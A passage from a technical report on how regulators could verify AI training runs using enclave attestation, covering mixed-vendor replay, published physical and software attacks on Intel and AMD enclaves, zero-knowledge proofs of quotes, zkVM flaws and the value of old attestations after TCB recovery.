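In a composite attestation, the two vendors cover different parts of the run. A second vendor reduces the need for trust only if its chips check the same work as the first vendor's, because a developer who had broken one make of chip would then still have to break the other.

### Replaying a run on two makes of chip

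Records like AFTUNE's would allow such a check, because enclaves of different makes can replay them. The developer would train once on ordinary GPUs and send the regulator its commitments. The rest might go like this:

1. The regulator picks blocks of the run at random and sends the list to an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave, with a fresh nonce for each.
2. Each enclave loads the recorded inputs, checks them against the commitments and replays the blocks.
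3. Each enclave signs the commitments it used and whether its results matched the record.
4. The regulator accepts the run only if both signatures are valid, both cover the same commitments and both report a match.

Suppose the developer has stolen an Intel signing key and falsified block 40. It can forge Intel's approval of that block, but the AMD enclave will replay it and report a mismatch. (The two chips may round differently, so the enclaves need either reproducible arithmetic or a tolerance.)

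The two enclaves could run at the same time, so the audit need not take longer than with one, and nobody has to train the model twice.

The regulator could also give each vendor different blocks. If 14 of 140 blocks are false, a random sample of 14 includes at least one false block 79% of the time, and two separate samples of 14 do so 96% of the time. If the developer has a stolen Intel key, only the AMD sample counts, and the chance is 79% whether the vendors get the same blocks or different ones. Separate samples are therefore better at catching the developer, but shared blocks are better at exposing a broken chip, because two honest enclaves should agree about the same block. A regulator might want mostly separate blocks, with a few in common.

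The second vendor strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy, since either enclave could leak the weights it handles.

### Existing designs with mixed enclaves

Most published designs that mix vendors come from blockchains. *TeeRollup* (Wen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rollup whose machines use different types of enclave. At least f + 1 machines must sign each result, which protects against up to f compromised machines.

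This rule requires approvals from separate machines, but those machines can share a vendor. The prototype used AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX and SGX (SGX protects only part of a program's memory). Chuang and colleagues found that SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single Intel-signed enclave. They could sign false reports of either type with that enclave's key from one machine. If f were 1, a forger with such a key could supply one SGX signature and one TDX signature, and the blockchain might count them as two independent approvals. A regulator should therefore count the vendors behind the approvals rather than the machines.

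In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) split secrets among 3t + 1 machines so that t compromised machines reveal nothing. They assume that each type and version of enclave needs its own exploit. Their prototype uses three types: SGX, TDX and CSV, which comes from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. But with only three types, at least t + 1 machines must share one. With four machines, for instance, t is 1 and at least two share a type. A flaw in every version of that type would therefore compromise more than t machines.

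TeeDAO can also remove machines with known flaws and refresh the secret pieces, so that pieces stolen earlier become useless. It identifies hardware flaws mainly from the vendors' revocation lists and attestation data, so this works only if the vendors treat a flaw as something to fix.

The messaging service Signal splits users' recovery secrets among Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (the current version of SEV) and Amazon's Nitro. According to its *SecureValueRecovery2* documentation, an attacker would have to break all three to extract the secrets. Splitting works well for a short secret, but an enclave that replays training needs all the weights in its block.

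None of these designs covers training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's working paper comes closest, as it proposes repeating computations on machines with different trusted computing bases.

### Two makes, one kind of attack

Wen and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to breach chips from different vendors at once. Xu and colleagues point out that past attacks on Intel and AMD exploited different weaknesses. In autumn 2025, however, researchers published three physical attacks on server enclaves, two of which worked against both Intel and AMD. The figures below come from Chuang and colleagues, The Hacker News (2025) and the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

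| Attack | Target | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | The machine's attestation key, in under 45 minutes | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, with newer DDR5 memory | A key that can certify false attestation keys, in about 15 minutes | Under $1,000 |
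| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

All three attacks require physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They extracted the Intel key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". According to the essay, they then forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as "UpToDate".

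One compromised machine can endanger a whole network. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap researchers forged attestation quotes on the Phala and Secret blockchain networks and obtained keys that let them decrypt contract data across each network.

The AMD result was less severe because Chuang and colleagues didn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key. That difference would help the regulator only if AMD's security processor signed every result directly. If the replay enclave signed results with a key in its own memory, an attacker would need only that key, and the TEE.fail attack extracted keys of that kind.

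### The cause that Intel and AMD share

Both vendors use deterministic memory encryption, so someone who watches the memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but only up to 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened the encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte. A recent AMD feature, ciphertext hiding, stops the host's software from reading the encrypted data, but it does not stop a device attached to the memory.

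AMD, like Intel, excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason AMD plans no mitigations. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by the DDR5 attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing chips. TCB recovery therefore can't repair the flaw, and a system like TeeDAO may never receive a notice to remove the affected machines.

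This is a common-mode failure. A developer that owns the servers and can buy the equipment probably has a much higher chance of defeating both checks than the 2% calculated earlier.

### Flaws that a second vendor does catch

Many other flaws affect only one vendor. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD attestation reports by controlling the server's software, without physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) also used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. With that secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including patched ones. Neither attack would let a developer forge the Intel enclave's result.

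Software attacks matter because an operator could run them on many servers without opening the machines. Vendors are also more willing to fix them than physical attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's advisory on Fabricked, a software attack, lists firmware updates, whereas AMD plans none for TEE.fail, a physical attack. During the weeks or months before a fix reaches every server, a second vendor could be the regulator's only working check.

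These examples don't show that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study the equivalent Intel mechanism too but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented.

A second vendor also helps if the first one misuses its keys. A dishonest Intel employee who certified a false attestation key couldn't make an AMD enclave approve a false block. The protection is weaker against the US government, which could pressure both companies because they are American. The Ritual employee who wrote the essay suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell and that the government could secretly demand them, but calls this speculative.

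### Evidence of where the machine is

If the vendors won't defend against physical attacks, the regulator needs some other reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. A quote doesn't provide one, because it doesn't include the machine's location. In the essay's example, running Google's published firmware in a basement would produce a quote that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. A custody endorsement addresses this by adding a signed statement of who physically controls the machine.

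*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Data Center Execution Assurance. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a computer started and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. The verifier checks that the measurements in the TDX quote match the TPM's. The design also links the quote to the TPM so that both must come from the same physical machine. This is meant to stop an operator from combining genuine evidence from different computers, as happened with the borrowed GPU report.

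The researchers tested their design on Intel servers in Google's cloud. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's enclaves, which can't record later software measurements in the way it needs.

A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a registry of machines. Human witnesses check that a particular provider has a particular chip. The project plans to add the TPM method and then continuous monitoring. Without monitoring, an inspection shows only where the chip was that day, and an operator could attach a device afterwards.

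Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. Every TDX quote contains an identifier for the processor, and the operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with that identifier. A factory reset changes the identifier, so old endorsements stop working. According to the essay, nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Status in the essay, written before mid-2026 |
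|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company that certifies the TPM | Research prototype |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Human witnesses | Inspections have begun, but the public can't search the registry |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The operator | Intel has published the specification but not the tools |
| Azure's attestation certificates | Microsoft | In use for Intel and AMD machines |

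### Trusting the operator again

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate who runs a chip from who secures it. Custody endorsements partly undo this separation, because the regulator has to trust the operator not to attack the chip and to keep other attackers away from it.

That trust can be reasonable, because large cloud companies protect their data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. Anyone attaching a device would have to get past all of these, probably with help from several employees, any of whom might report it. Rezabek and colleagues treat the cloud company as a disinterested third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from an attack. This assumption seems weaker for AI training, because Google trains its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in companies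 that do.

An endorsement provides very little protection when the developer runs its own data centre, because the developer would be vouching for itself. Its signature would only confirm that it had access to the memory. The regulator could instead require the replay enclaves to run at an independent cloud company while training stays where it is. This seems practical because replay needs far fewer machines than training. However, the developer would have to send encrypted weights to that company and trust it not to attack the enclaves.

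The operator's government might also order it to help attack an enclave. The essay cites US national security letters, which require companies to hand over records and forbid them to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. They normally cover customer records, so forcing a cloud company to help attack an enclave would probably require another legal power. Even so, a foreign developer or regulator can't assume that a company would refuse its own government or be free to disclose the order.

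### When rival states distrust each other's chips

For an agreement between the United States and China, Intel and AMD together provide little diversity, because one government has authority over both. TeeDAO's prototype suggests another pairing, since the same system runs on Intel and Hygon chips. The two countries could require both an Intel enclave and a Hygon enclave to approve each replayed block. (Hygon's first server processors used a design licensed from AMD, so pairing it with AMD might be riskier than pairing it with Intel.)

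Each side would then have a signature from a vendor it trusts, but not two independent checks. An American regulator inspecting a Chinese developer would have to assume that China could obtain Hygon's keys, so the Hygon signature would give it almost no assurance and it would have to rely on the Intel enclave. If that enclave were in the developer's data centre, the developer could attack it with equipment like TEE.fail's.

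Moving the Intel machine to the United States would solve the regulator's problem, but the Americans could then attack the enclave and read China's weights. A data centre in a third country would be a compromise, although both sides would have to trust the host's guards and courts. Inspectors from both countries could also guard the machines together. They would have to watch continuously, since extracting a key took only about 15 minutes.

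Tamper-resistant hardware with a public design could reduce the need for guards. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open chips that would protect their keys even from someone who physically holds the chip. One part of the project is a four-year programme to develop a signing device that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. The complete enclave still needs a feasibility study.

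## What does a zero-knowledge proof of an enclave attestation prove?

Somebody has to check the quotes from whichever chips a regulator accepts. An ordinary computer can check one in less than a second. Checking one on a blockchain is expensive because the blockchain charges for every calculation, so several companies run the checking program inside a zkVM and send the blockchain a short proof that the quote passed. A regulator might want such a proof for other reasons, such as checking a whole cluster at once.

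### How to check an Intel quote

A verifier follows a chain of signatures from Intel's root certificate down to the quote. Intel issues a certificate for a key that belongs to a single machine. That key signs a report on the quoting enclave, a small Intel program on the same machine, and the report contains the hash of an attestation key. The quoting enclave signs the quote with the attestation key. The steps below draw on *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a post by developers of the Phala blockchain network, and on datachainlab's code, described later.

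1. Parse the quote. The verifier reads its version, the type of enclave (SGX or TDX), the report on the developer's enclave, the signatures and the machine's certificate.
2. Check the certificates. The machine's certificate must lead, through an intermediate one, to Intel's root.
3. Check the revocation lists. Intel signs lists of certificates that it no longer stands behind, and none of the certificates in the chain may appear on them.
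4. Check the quoting enclave. The machine's key must have signed its report, its identity must match a description signed by Intel, and the report must contain the hash of the attestation key.
5. Check the signature. The attestation key must have signed the quote's header and the report on the developer's enclave.
6. Look up the platform's security version. Intel signs a table that gives each version a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", and lists the security advisories that apply.
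7. Compare the measurement with the regulator's list of approved programs, and the free field with the nonce and commitment that the regulator expects.

Only the last of the seven steps depends on what the customer wants to know, so general-purpose checking programs usually leave that step to whoever receives the result.

### The same program in a zkVM

Developers call a program that runs inside a zkVM the guest. datachainlab's *zkDCAP* is a guest for RISC Zero, one of the zkVMs that Taiko accepts, and it carries out the first six steps. (DCAP is Intel's current attestation scheme.) Its inputs are the quote, the collateral and the time, all supplied by the prover. None of them has to become public. The guest publishes:

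- the type of quote and the report on the enclave, including the measurement and the free field;
- the platform's status, its processor family and any security advisories;
- a hash of the root certificate;
- the period during which all the collateral is valid;
- the lowest TCB evaluation number in the collateral, which shows how recent Intel's table of security versions was.

The receiver has to check most of this output. If it ignored the hash of the root certificate, for example, a prover could create its own root, use it to sign a false machine certificate and false collateral, and obtain a valid proof that the quote passed.

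The guest publishes a validity period because a zkVM has no reliable clock, and a prover could enter last year's date to make expired collateral look current. The period covers only the dates on which all the collateral is valid. For example, if the table of security versions is valid from 1 to 31 March and a revocation list from 10 March to 9 April, the guest publishes 10 to 31 March. A blockchain contract then checks that period against the current block's timestamp.

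Intel supplies older tables alongside the latest one, commonly up to 12 months behind, to give operators time to install updates. A machine with a recently discovered flaw can therefore still be "UpToDate" in an old table. zkDCAP lets the contract use the TCB evaluation number to reject any result based on a table older than the newest one it has recorded, provided at least one operator keeps fetching new tables from Intel. Automata, a company whose contracts check quotes on more than 20 blockchains, uses Intel's "standard" table by default, which datachainlab warns may be the older version. Automata's users can choose a different table, and a regulator probably should.

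A receiver also has to know which guest produced the proof. Another project with the same name, reliqlabs' *zkDCAP*, divides the check into ten steps and offers two guests for the SP1 zkVM. The full guest proves all ten steps, but the "lite" guest proves only steps 4 to 10 and takes the results of the first three as inputs. Either guest can prove that a quote passed, but a receiver of a lite proof needs some other reason to trust the results of the first three steps.

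### How much does the proof save?

Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, which users pay for. Checking an Intel quote directly takes a lot of gas because the contract has to read certificates and verify P-256 signatures, which Ethereum originally had no built-in function for. Checking a succinct proof takes much less gas.

| | Automata | datachainlab | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkVM | RISC Zero, SP1; Pico for local testing | RISC Zero | RISC Zero |
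| Intel quotes | SGX and TDX | SGX and TDX | SGX |
| Proving time | 2–5 minutes with RISC Zero, under 2 with SP1 | Not published | 8 hours on a 64-core server without a GPU |
| Gas to check the proof | About 300,000 | Not published | About 250,000 |
| Gas to check the quote directly | 4–5 million | Not published | Not published |

The figures for Automata and Phala date from 2024, so they are a rough guide. Version 1.1 of Automata's contracts also supports a built-in P-256 check added by Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, according to Automata's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP*. This should make direct checking cheaper. The saving is larger for Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Espresso, a blockchain project that uses Automata's tools, reports a fall from 63 million gas to about 260,000.

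A zero-knowledge proof of an attestation is of little use to a regulator with its own computer, which can check the quote directly in a fraction of a second instead of waiting two minutes for the proof. The proof is more useful when the regulator has many quotes to check or when the developer wants to hide which machines it used.

The earlier cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers. Checking their 1,250 quotes directly on Ethereum would take 5 to 6 billion gas, while checking a separate proof for each quote would take about 375 million. A guest that checked all the quotes, or combined the separate proofs, could reduce the total to roughly the gas for one proof, plus whatever it takes to publish the results. Proving would still take two to five minutes per quote, so one prover would need between 42 and 104 hours, although several provers could share the work.

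### Hiding which machine signed

A quote normally reveals which machine produced it, because the machine's certificate comes with it. zkDCAP's output omits the certificate and gives only the processor family. A cloud company could use this to hide how many servers it has or which of them a customer uses.

But the developer must make sure the proof itself reveals nothing more. GitLab's *RISC Zero zkVM notes on zero-knowledge* (2024) reports that RISC Zero, like several similar systems, did not meet the requirements for claiming provable zero knowledge. A developer who outsources the proving also reveals the quote to the proving company.

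Hiding the machine's identity can hurt the regulator too. If a forger signs a thousand false quotes with one stolen machine key, a regulator who sees the quotes will find the same certificate on all of them, which should look suspicious. If zero-knowledge proofs hide the certificate, the quotes could appear to come from a thousand different machines. The regulator also needs the machine's identity to check a custody endorsement.

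A guest could solve both problems without revealing the machine by checking the endorsement as another private input and publishing a hash of the machine's identifier combined with the regulator's nonce. Two quotes from the same machine would then produce the same hash within one audit, but nobody could use the hashes to track the machine across audits.

### A valid proof of a false quote

Let V be the guest program and o the output it publishes. The proof shows that the prover had a quote Q, collateral C and a time t for which

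V(Q, C, t) = o.

A zero-knowledge proof of an enclave attestation shows that a quote passed a particular set of rules, judged against particular collateral at a particular time, but not that the enclave existed. A forger with a stolen machine key can write any report, sign it and give it to the zkVM's guest program, and it will pass the program's checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Chuang and colleagues tested such a forgery on Automata's on-chain verifier on a test network, and that it passed. It would have passed the same checks in a zkVM.

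The verdict on a quote can change when the collateral changes. The researchers had also set up a bot that produced false quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists and asked verifiers to download them again after 9 November 2025. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes, but the bot's sample checking tool contained an old list and still accepted them. A zkVM could produce a correct proof of either verdict.

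A dishonest prover would choose the old revocation list and could keep using it until it expired, because zkDCAP's output includes nothing that identifies the list. According to datachainlab, collateral usually lasts about 30 days after download. The receiver could shorten the time an old list remains usable by requiring the published validity period to have at least 25 days left, which would exclude any 30-day list more than about five days old.

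Automata stores collateral in public contracts, so individual verifiers no longer make the choice. According to Automata's *Onchain PCCS*, somebody still has to keep the store up to date, and the verifier still has to check its contents.

Every verdict relies on Intel to certify only genuine machines, keep its root key safe and disclose processor flaws, even when the collateral comes from a copy of Intel's service. Phala's *Verifying TEE Onchain with RiscZero zkVM* (2024) claims that getting collateral from Intel's service adds no trust in Intel, because anyone can run a copy. A copy can't alter files that Intel has signed, but it can withhold new ones.

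### Mistakes in the guest

A zkVM proves that the guest program ran as written, even if the program has mistakes in it. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* reports that the quote-checking library used by Phala's dstack software had no revocation checks. If a guest used a library without these checks, a revoked machine could obtain a valid proof.

Automata's code has had related problems. Trail of Bits' *Automata* (2025), a security review from February, lists three high-severity findings. The contracts could accept expired or irrelevant revocation lists, a prover could bypass the root revocation check, and the RISC Zero and SP1 paths might accept expired certificates. Seven months later, the security company OpenZeppelin audited a verifier that the rollup Jovay had built on Automata's code. OpenZeppelin (2025) reports that the code needed a patch to check the collateral's dates correctly.

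OpenZeppelin also points out that Jovay's owner controls the list of approved measurements. Someone who stole the owner's key could add a malicious program to the list and then get genuine quotes for it. A regulator that keeps its own list doesn't depend on a blockchain project's owner, but must protect the list just as carefully.

### When the zkVM is wrong

A correct guest program is not enough if the zkVM can prove a false result. A zkVM enforces each instruction with equations, and a missing equation may let a prover choose the result. In June 2025, OSV's *GHSA-g3qg-6746-3mg9* (2025) disclosed a flaw of this kind in RISC Zero versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. The flaw affected instructions that combine the values of two registers (small storage slots in a processor) and write the result to a third. A prover could make the zkVM treat the two inputs as the same value.

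HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* gives an example in which a dishonest prover could produce a valid proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, the answer for 5 divided by 5, instead of 2. A quote check could be vulnerable to the same trick, because programs often compare two values by subtracting one from the other and testing for zero. If the zkVM uses the same value twice, the difference is always zero, and a wrong hash may appear to match. A forger might then have been able to prove that a false quote was valid without stealing any key from Intel.

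A researcher had reported the flaw through RISC Zero's bug bounty programme. RISC Zero rated it critical, released version 2.1.0 and used an emergency stop to disable the affected verifiers on blockchains. (The score in OSV's database is only 2.7 out of 10, so a regulator that reacted only to high scores would have missed it.)

In a second case, disclosed that October, the equations were correct, but the computer running the zkVM could answer a guest's request for input with a response that overwrote any part of the guest's memory. The prover could use this to run its own code inside the guest, according to *CVE-2025-61588* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The proof would still carry the approved guest's identifier.

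Developers had to rebuild their guests with corrected software (RISC Zero, 2025). A rebuilt guest gets a new identifier, so a receiver also has to stop accepting the old one. RISC Zero's tool for combining many proofs also contained a vulnerable guest, and the company disabled the verifiers it ran for that tool. A regulator that had used the tool to combine a cluster's quotes into one proof would have had to start again.

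Other reviews suggest that such flaws aren't unusual. Veridise, another security company, found three critical cases of missing equations in RISC Zero during a 16-week review and helped fix them. zkSecurity found seven bugs across SP1, Pico and OpenVM through testing. None let a prover prove a false result, but such bugs can prevent an honest prover from producing a proof or make a zkVM run a program incorrectly.

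Automata can support several versions of a guest or zkVM at once, which gives users time to move to a new one. The zkVM's makers can freeze a flawed version, after which proofs made with it fail verification. Freezing it immediately blocks honest developers until they upgrade, but leaving it active lets forgers use it. If the flaw allows false proofs, a regulator is clearly better off with honest developers blocked for a while.

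Requiring proofs from both RISC Zero and SP1, as one of Taiko's accepted pairs does, would guard against a flaw in either zkVM, but not against a mistake in code that both guest programs share. Automata designed its checking library to run in both zkVMs, and datachainlab started from the same library but has changed it considerably.

### Joining the quote to sampled training steps

A proof about the quote and proofs of sampled training steps could make up for some of each other's weaknesses if both concern the same run. The following sketch does not describe an existing system. It uses the hash chain described earlier, where N is the regulator's nonce, n is the number of steps, hₙ is the last link and wₙ is the commitment to the final weights.

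1. When training ends, the enclave calculates x = H(N, n, hₙ, wₙ) and puts x in the free field of a new quote.
2. The developer sends the regulator the list of commitments from the chain, along with a proof that the quote passed. The proof publishes x, the measurement and the platform's status.
3. The regulator recalculates hₙ and x from the list, and checks that x matches. Only then does it choose steps at random.
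4. For each chosen step i, the developer proves that f(Wᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (Wᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁). The weights, optimiser state and batch stay private, but the proof publishes their commitments.
5. The regulator accepts the run only if those commitments are the ones listed for step i.

The value x ties the quote and the training steps to the same run, but only if the verifier reads x from the right bytes of the quote. OpenZeppelin found that Jovay's verifier looked for the commitment in the wrong place in one type of SGX quote. Jovay's developers fixed the code and said they would use only a newer type of quote.

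If everything works, the regulator learns that an approved program recorded this run on a machine with the stated status, and that the sampled steps in the record are correct. The regulator still relies on the enclave for the other steps. The table shows what the regulator can still conclude after a failure.

| What has failed | Proof about the quote | Proofs of sampled steps |
|---|---|---|
| A machine key is stolen | Shows only that someone with the key signed x | Still show that the sampled steps are correct |
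| The guest for quotes has a bug | May accept a bad quote | Still show that the sampled steps are correct |
| The zkVM used for both has a soundness bug | May be false | May be false |

With a stolen key, the developer could do more than falsify unsampled steps. It could also invent the record's history: the step proofs would show that the declared batches lead from one set of weights to the next, but not that the run began where the developer says or that the approved program carried it out. (A run in a GPU enclave would have a further gap, because these guests check only the CPU's quote. Another guest would have to check NVIDIA's report.)

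The last row describes a common-mode failure that could occur if the regulator used one zkVM for both the quotes and the training steps. Someone who exploited a soundness bug in that zkVM might be able to forge both kinds of proof without a stolen key or correct training steps. The regulator can avoid this by checking the quotes directly and using the zkVM only for the training steps. If the developer insists on hiding its machines, the regulator could ask for the two kinds of proof to come from different zkVMs.

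## What is an old training attestation worth after its enclave is broken?

Suppose an enclave signs the record of a training run in April, and in October the chip's vendor discloses a flaw that the chip has had since it was made. The developer may already have released the model, and the regulator must decide whether to still trust the April record. Vendors have a procedure for such flaws, but it is designed to determine which machines to trust from then on.

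### How a vendor restores trust in a flawed chip

The procedure is called TCB recovery. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* sets out how it works for Intel's chips:

1. **Disclosure.** Intel publishes an advisory about the flaw and lists the affected processors. Researchers may have told Intel about it months earlier.
2. **Patch.** Intel releases new microcode (low-level code inside the processor) or new TDX software. A machine can install some fixes while it runs. Others need a restart and a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, which comes from the computer's manufacturer.
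3. **New version data.** Intel signs a new table that raises the security version a machine needs for the best status. Each recovery has a number, so verifiers can tell a new table from an old one.
4. **Renewed credentials.** Intel issues new certificates for the machines' keys. The certificate that a machine receives depends on its patch level, according to Intel.
5. **Grace period.** A verifier can request the new table on the day of disclosure. If it doesn't, it keeps receiving an older one for a year, and unpatched machines still pass.

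The patch helps only with later quotes. A quote contains the machine's security version at the time of signing, so the April quote keeps the old version even if the developer patches the machine in October. Under the new table, the April quote becomes "OutOfDate". A fresh quote from the patched machine would be "UpToDate", but it would not be evidence of what happened in April.

Intel gives these dates for three recent recoveries:

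| Recovery | New table available on request | New table supplied by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

On this schedule, a verifier that used the default table in October 2026 could still give the best status to a machine without the February fixes. The grace period has grown. Valid tables used to be at most six weeks apart, according to Beekman (2025) in *Act now*, an article for the security company Fortanix. Intel then kept an outdated table valid for up to six months after a recovery in March 2024, and chose a 12-month period for the November 2024 recovery.

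AMD's security processor derives its report-signing key from the firmware's version numbers and a secret in the chip, so patched firmware signs with a new key and needs a new certificate from AMD. This works only while the secret is safe, which it wasn't in Shen and Qin's attack. NVIDIA relies on the reference values and revocation checks described earlier.

### Flawed machines that kept their trusted status

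*SoK*, a survey of attacks on Intel's SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence of the harm a grace period can do. One of its cases is ÆPIC Leak, the flaw that let attackers extract secrets using only software and then forge attestations. The survey and its companion website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, give the following dates for the case.

| Date | Event |
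|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel privately |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| Early October 2022 | Vulnerable machines still have Intel's best status, then called "TRUSTED" |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel carries out TCB recovery for some machines |
| January 2023 | Recovery reaches popular servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for the recovery |

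Intel brought the date forward only after van Schaik and colleagues contacted the company. By then, they had bought a vulnerable server, passed the attestation check of the Secret Network blockchain, and extracted a master key that could decrypt every private transaction on it. Secret stopped admitting new machines on 4 October and later changed the key, but nobody can make the old transactions private again.

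Manufacturers were also slow to release patches. Van Schaik and colleagues searched BIOS updates from six manufacturers for fixes to six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to offer a fix for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125, and these figures assume that every product eventually got a fix.

For ÆPIC Leak, Intel's online service evaluated the quotes, so every customer had the same grace period. A regulator can now apply a new table on the first day, but one that relies on the default waits 12 months, longer than the seven months Intel originally planned for ÆPIC Leak.

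### What did the flaw let an attacker do?

A machine can become "OutOfDate" because of a flaw that leaks a little data or one that leaks its signing key. To judge the April attestation, the regulator has to find out which kind of flaw it was.

| What the flaw allowed | Can the regulator still believe the April attestation by itself? |
|---|---|
| Reading secrets, but no signing key | Probably, although the weights and data may have leaked |
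| Altering execution | Only that the approved program started, not that its results are correct |
| Stealing an attestation key | No, because the developer could have written the quote |
| Stealing a key through a physical attack with no patch | Only with good evidence of who had access to the machine |

If the developer could read data but no signing key, the April record is probably true, because reading memory doesn't change a calculation. But a small leak can reveal more than the data that was read. In the attack on Secret, the researchers sampled only some of the values that the processor derives from an encryption key and worked out the rest from those. The regulator also has to consider other secrets in the enclave's memory, such as GOAT's random choice of steps to check or the key that signs a hash chain.

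Attacks such as Plundervolt and V0LTpwn can corrupt execution inside an enclave by changing the processor's voltage until it makes mistakes. The quote would be genuine and the approved code would have run, but some results could be wrong. Researchers used these attacks to extract encryption keys, but random errors seem a clumsy way to plant a backdoor in a model. A flaw that let the developer write to the enclave's memory would be much more useful for that. Intel's February 2026 recovery fixes an out-of-bounds write in TDX, a type of bug that can sometimes allow such access.

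Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that enclaves run critical calculations more than once and compare the results, because an attacker is very unlikely to disturb every run in the same way. Replaying a training step later on another machine applies the same idea.

A stolen attestation key does the most damage. Van Schaik and colleagues used a flaw called Foreshadow to steal one from an outdated Intel machine. They then took the Blu-ray player PowerDVD and ran its enclave code outside any enclave, and PowerDVD's server still sent it secret disc keys. If the October flaw also exposed attestation keys, the April quote alone doesn't show that an enclave ever ran. Revoking the machine's certificate stops new forgeries, but it also invalidates honest quotes that the machine signed before the theft.

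Physical attacks such as TEE.fail can also steal keys, but they don't trigger a TCB recovery because Intel and AMD consider them out of scope. The April quote therefore stays "UpToDate" unless some other flaw changes its status. The regulator can rely only on evidence of who has had custody of the processor, and that evidence may have to cover the time before the current owner installed it. Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, points out that someone could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its new owner installs it.

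A regulator could protect against that by having someone witness a factory reset before the run, then requiring a new custody endorsement and continuous guards. A reset in October would be too late, because it can't show who had access to the machine in April.

### What a timestamp adds

A developer who steals a signing key in November can forge a quote for April and copy in the nonce the regulator sent that month. A public timestamp prevents this. In April, the developer posts a hash of the quote on a public ledger, so anyone can later check that the quote existed by that date. If the quote contains the last link of the hash chain, the timestamp also covers every commitment in the training transcript.

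The nonce gives the earliest possible date for the quote, and the timestamp gives the latest. A regulator that received the quote in April already knows the latest possible date from its own files. The timestamp is for everyone else, such as a foreign government that suspects the regulator of helping the developer.

A timestamp can't show that nobody had exploited the flaw before April. SGX.Fail likewise concluded that nobody could know for certain whether anyone had tried the attack on Secret earlier. Intel and the researchers who found ÆPIC Leak knew about it eight months before the public did, and others could have found it independently. Secret's developers estimated from registration records that 4% of its nodes were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could have prepared the attack without leaving such a record.

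The date still matters, because far fewer people could have exploited the flaw in April than after it was published. An April timestamp is therefore fairly good evidence that a small company with no expertise in attacking chips did not exploit it, but much weaker evidence if the developer had a government's help.

### Should the regulator use April's rules or October's?

The regulator can judge the April quote by the table current at the time or by the newest one. The April table shows whether the developer used a machine that was in good standing then, which seems the fair test if the regulator is considering a penalty. The newest table is the better guide to whether the claim is true, because it accounts for the flaw.

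But a quote can also fail against the newest table for reasons unrelated to the run. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, it no longer looks for new flaws in that processor, and from the next recovery onwards it gives the processor no positive result. Under today's rules, every old quote will therefore eventually fail, including genuine ones.

The tables can also be wrong. Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel wrote in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the May 2025 table mistakenly required a BIOS update for some machines when a simpler update should have been enough. A regulator should probably treat a failure under the new rules as a reason to audit the run again, not as proof that the April claim was false.

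Repeating the April judgement takes some preparation. According to Automata's *DCAP Services*, the collateral expires at different times. The table and most revocation lists last 30 days, the root revocation list lasts a year, and a machine's certificate typically lasts seven years. Intel's checking library reports expired collateral but lets the verifier accept it. The verifier still needs a copy, though, and Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that a user can request a particular table from Intel only if it falls between the current default and the newest one.

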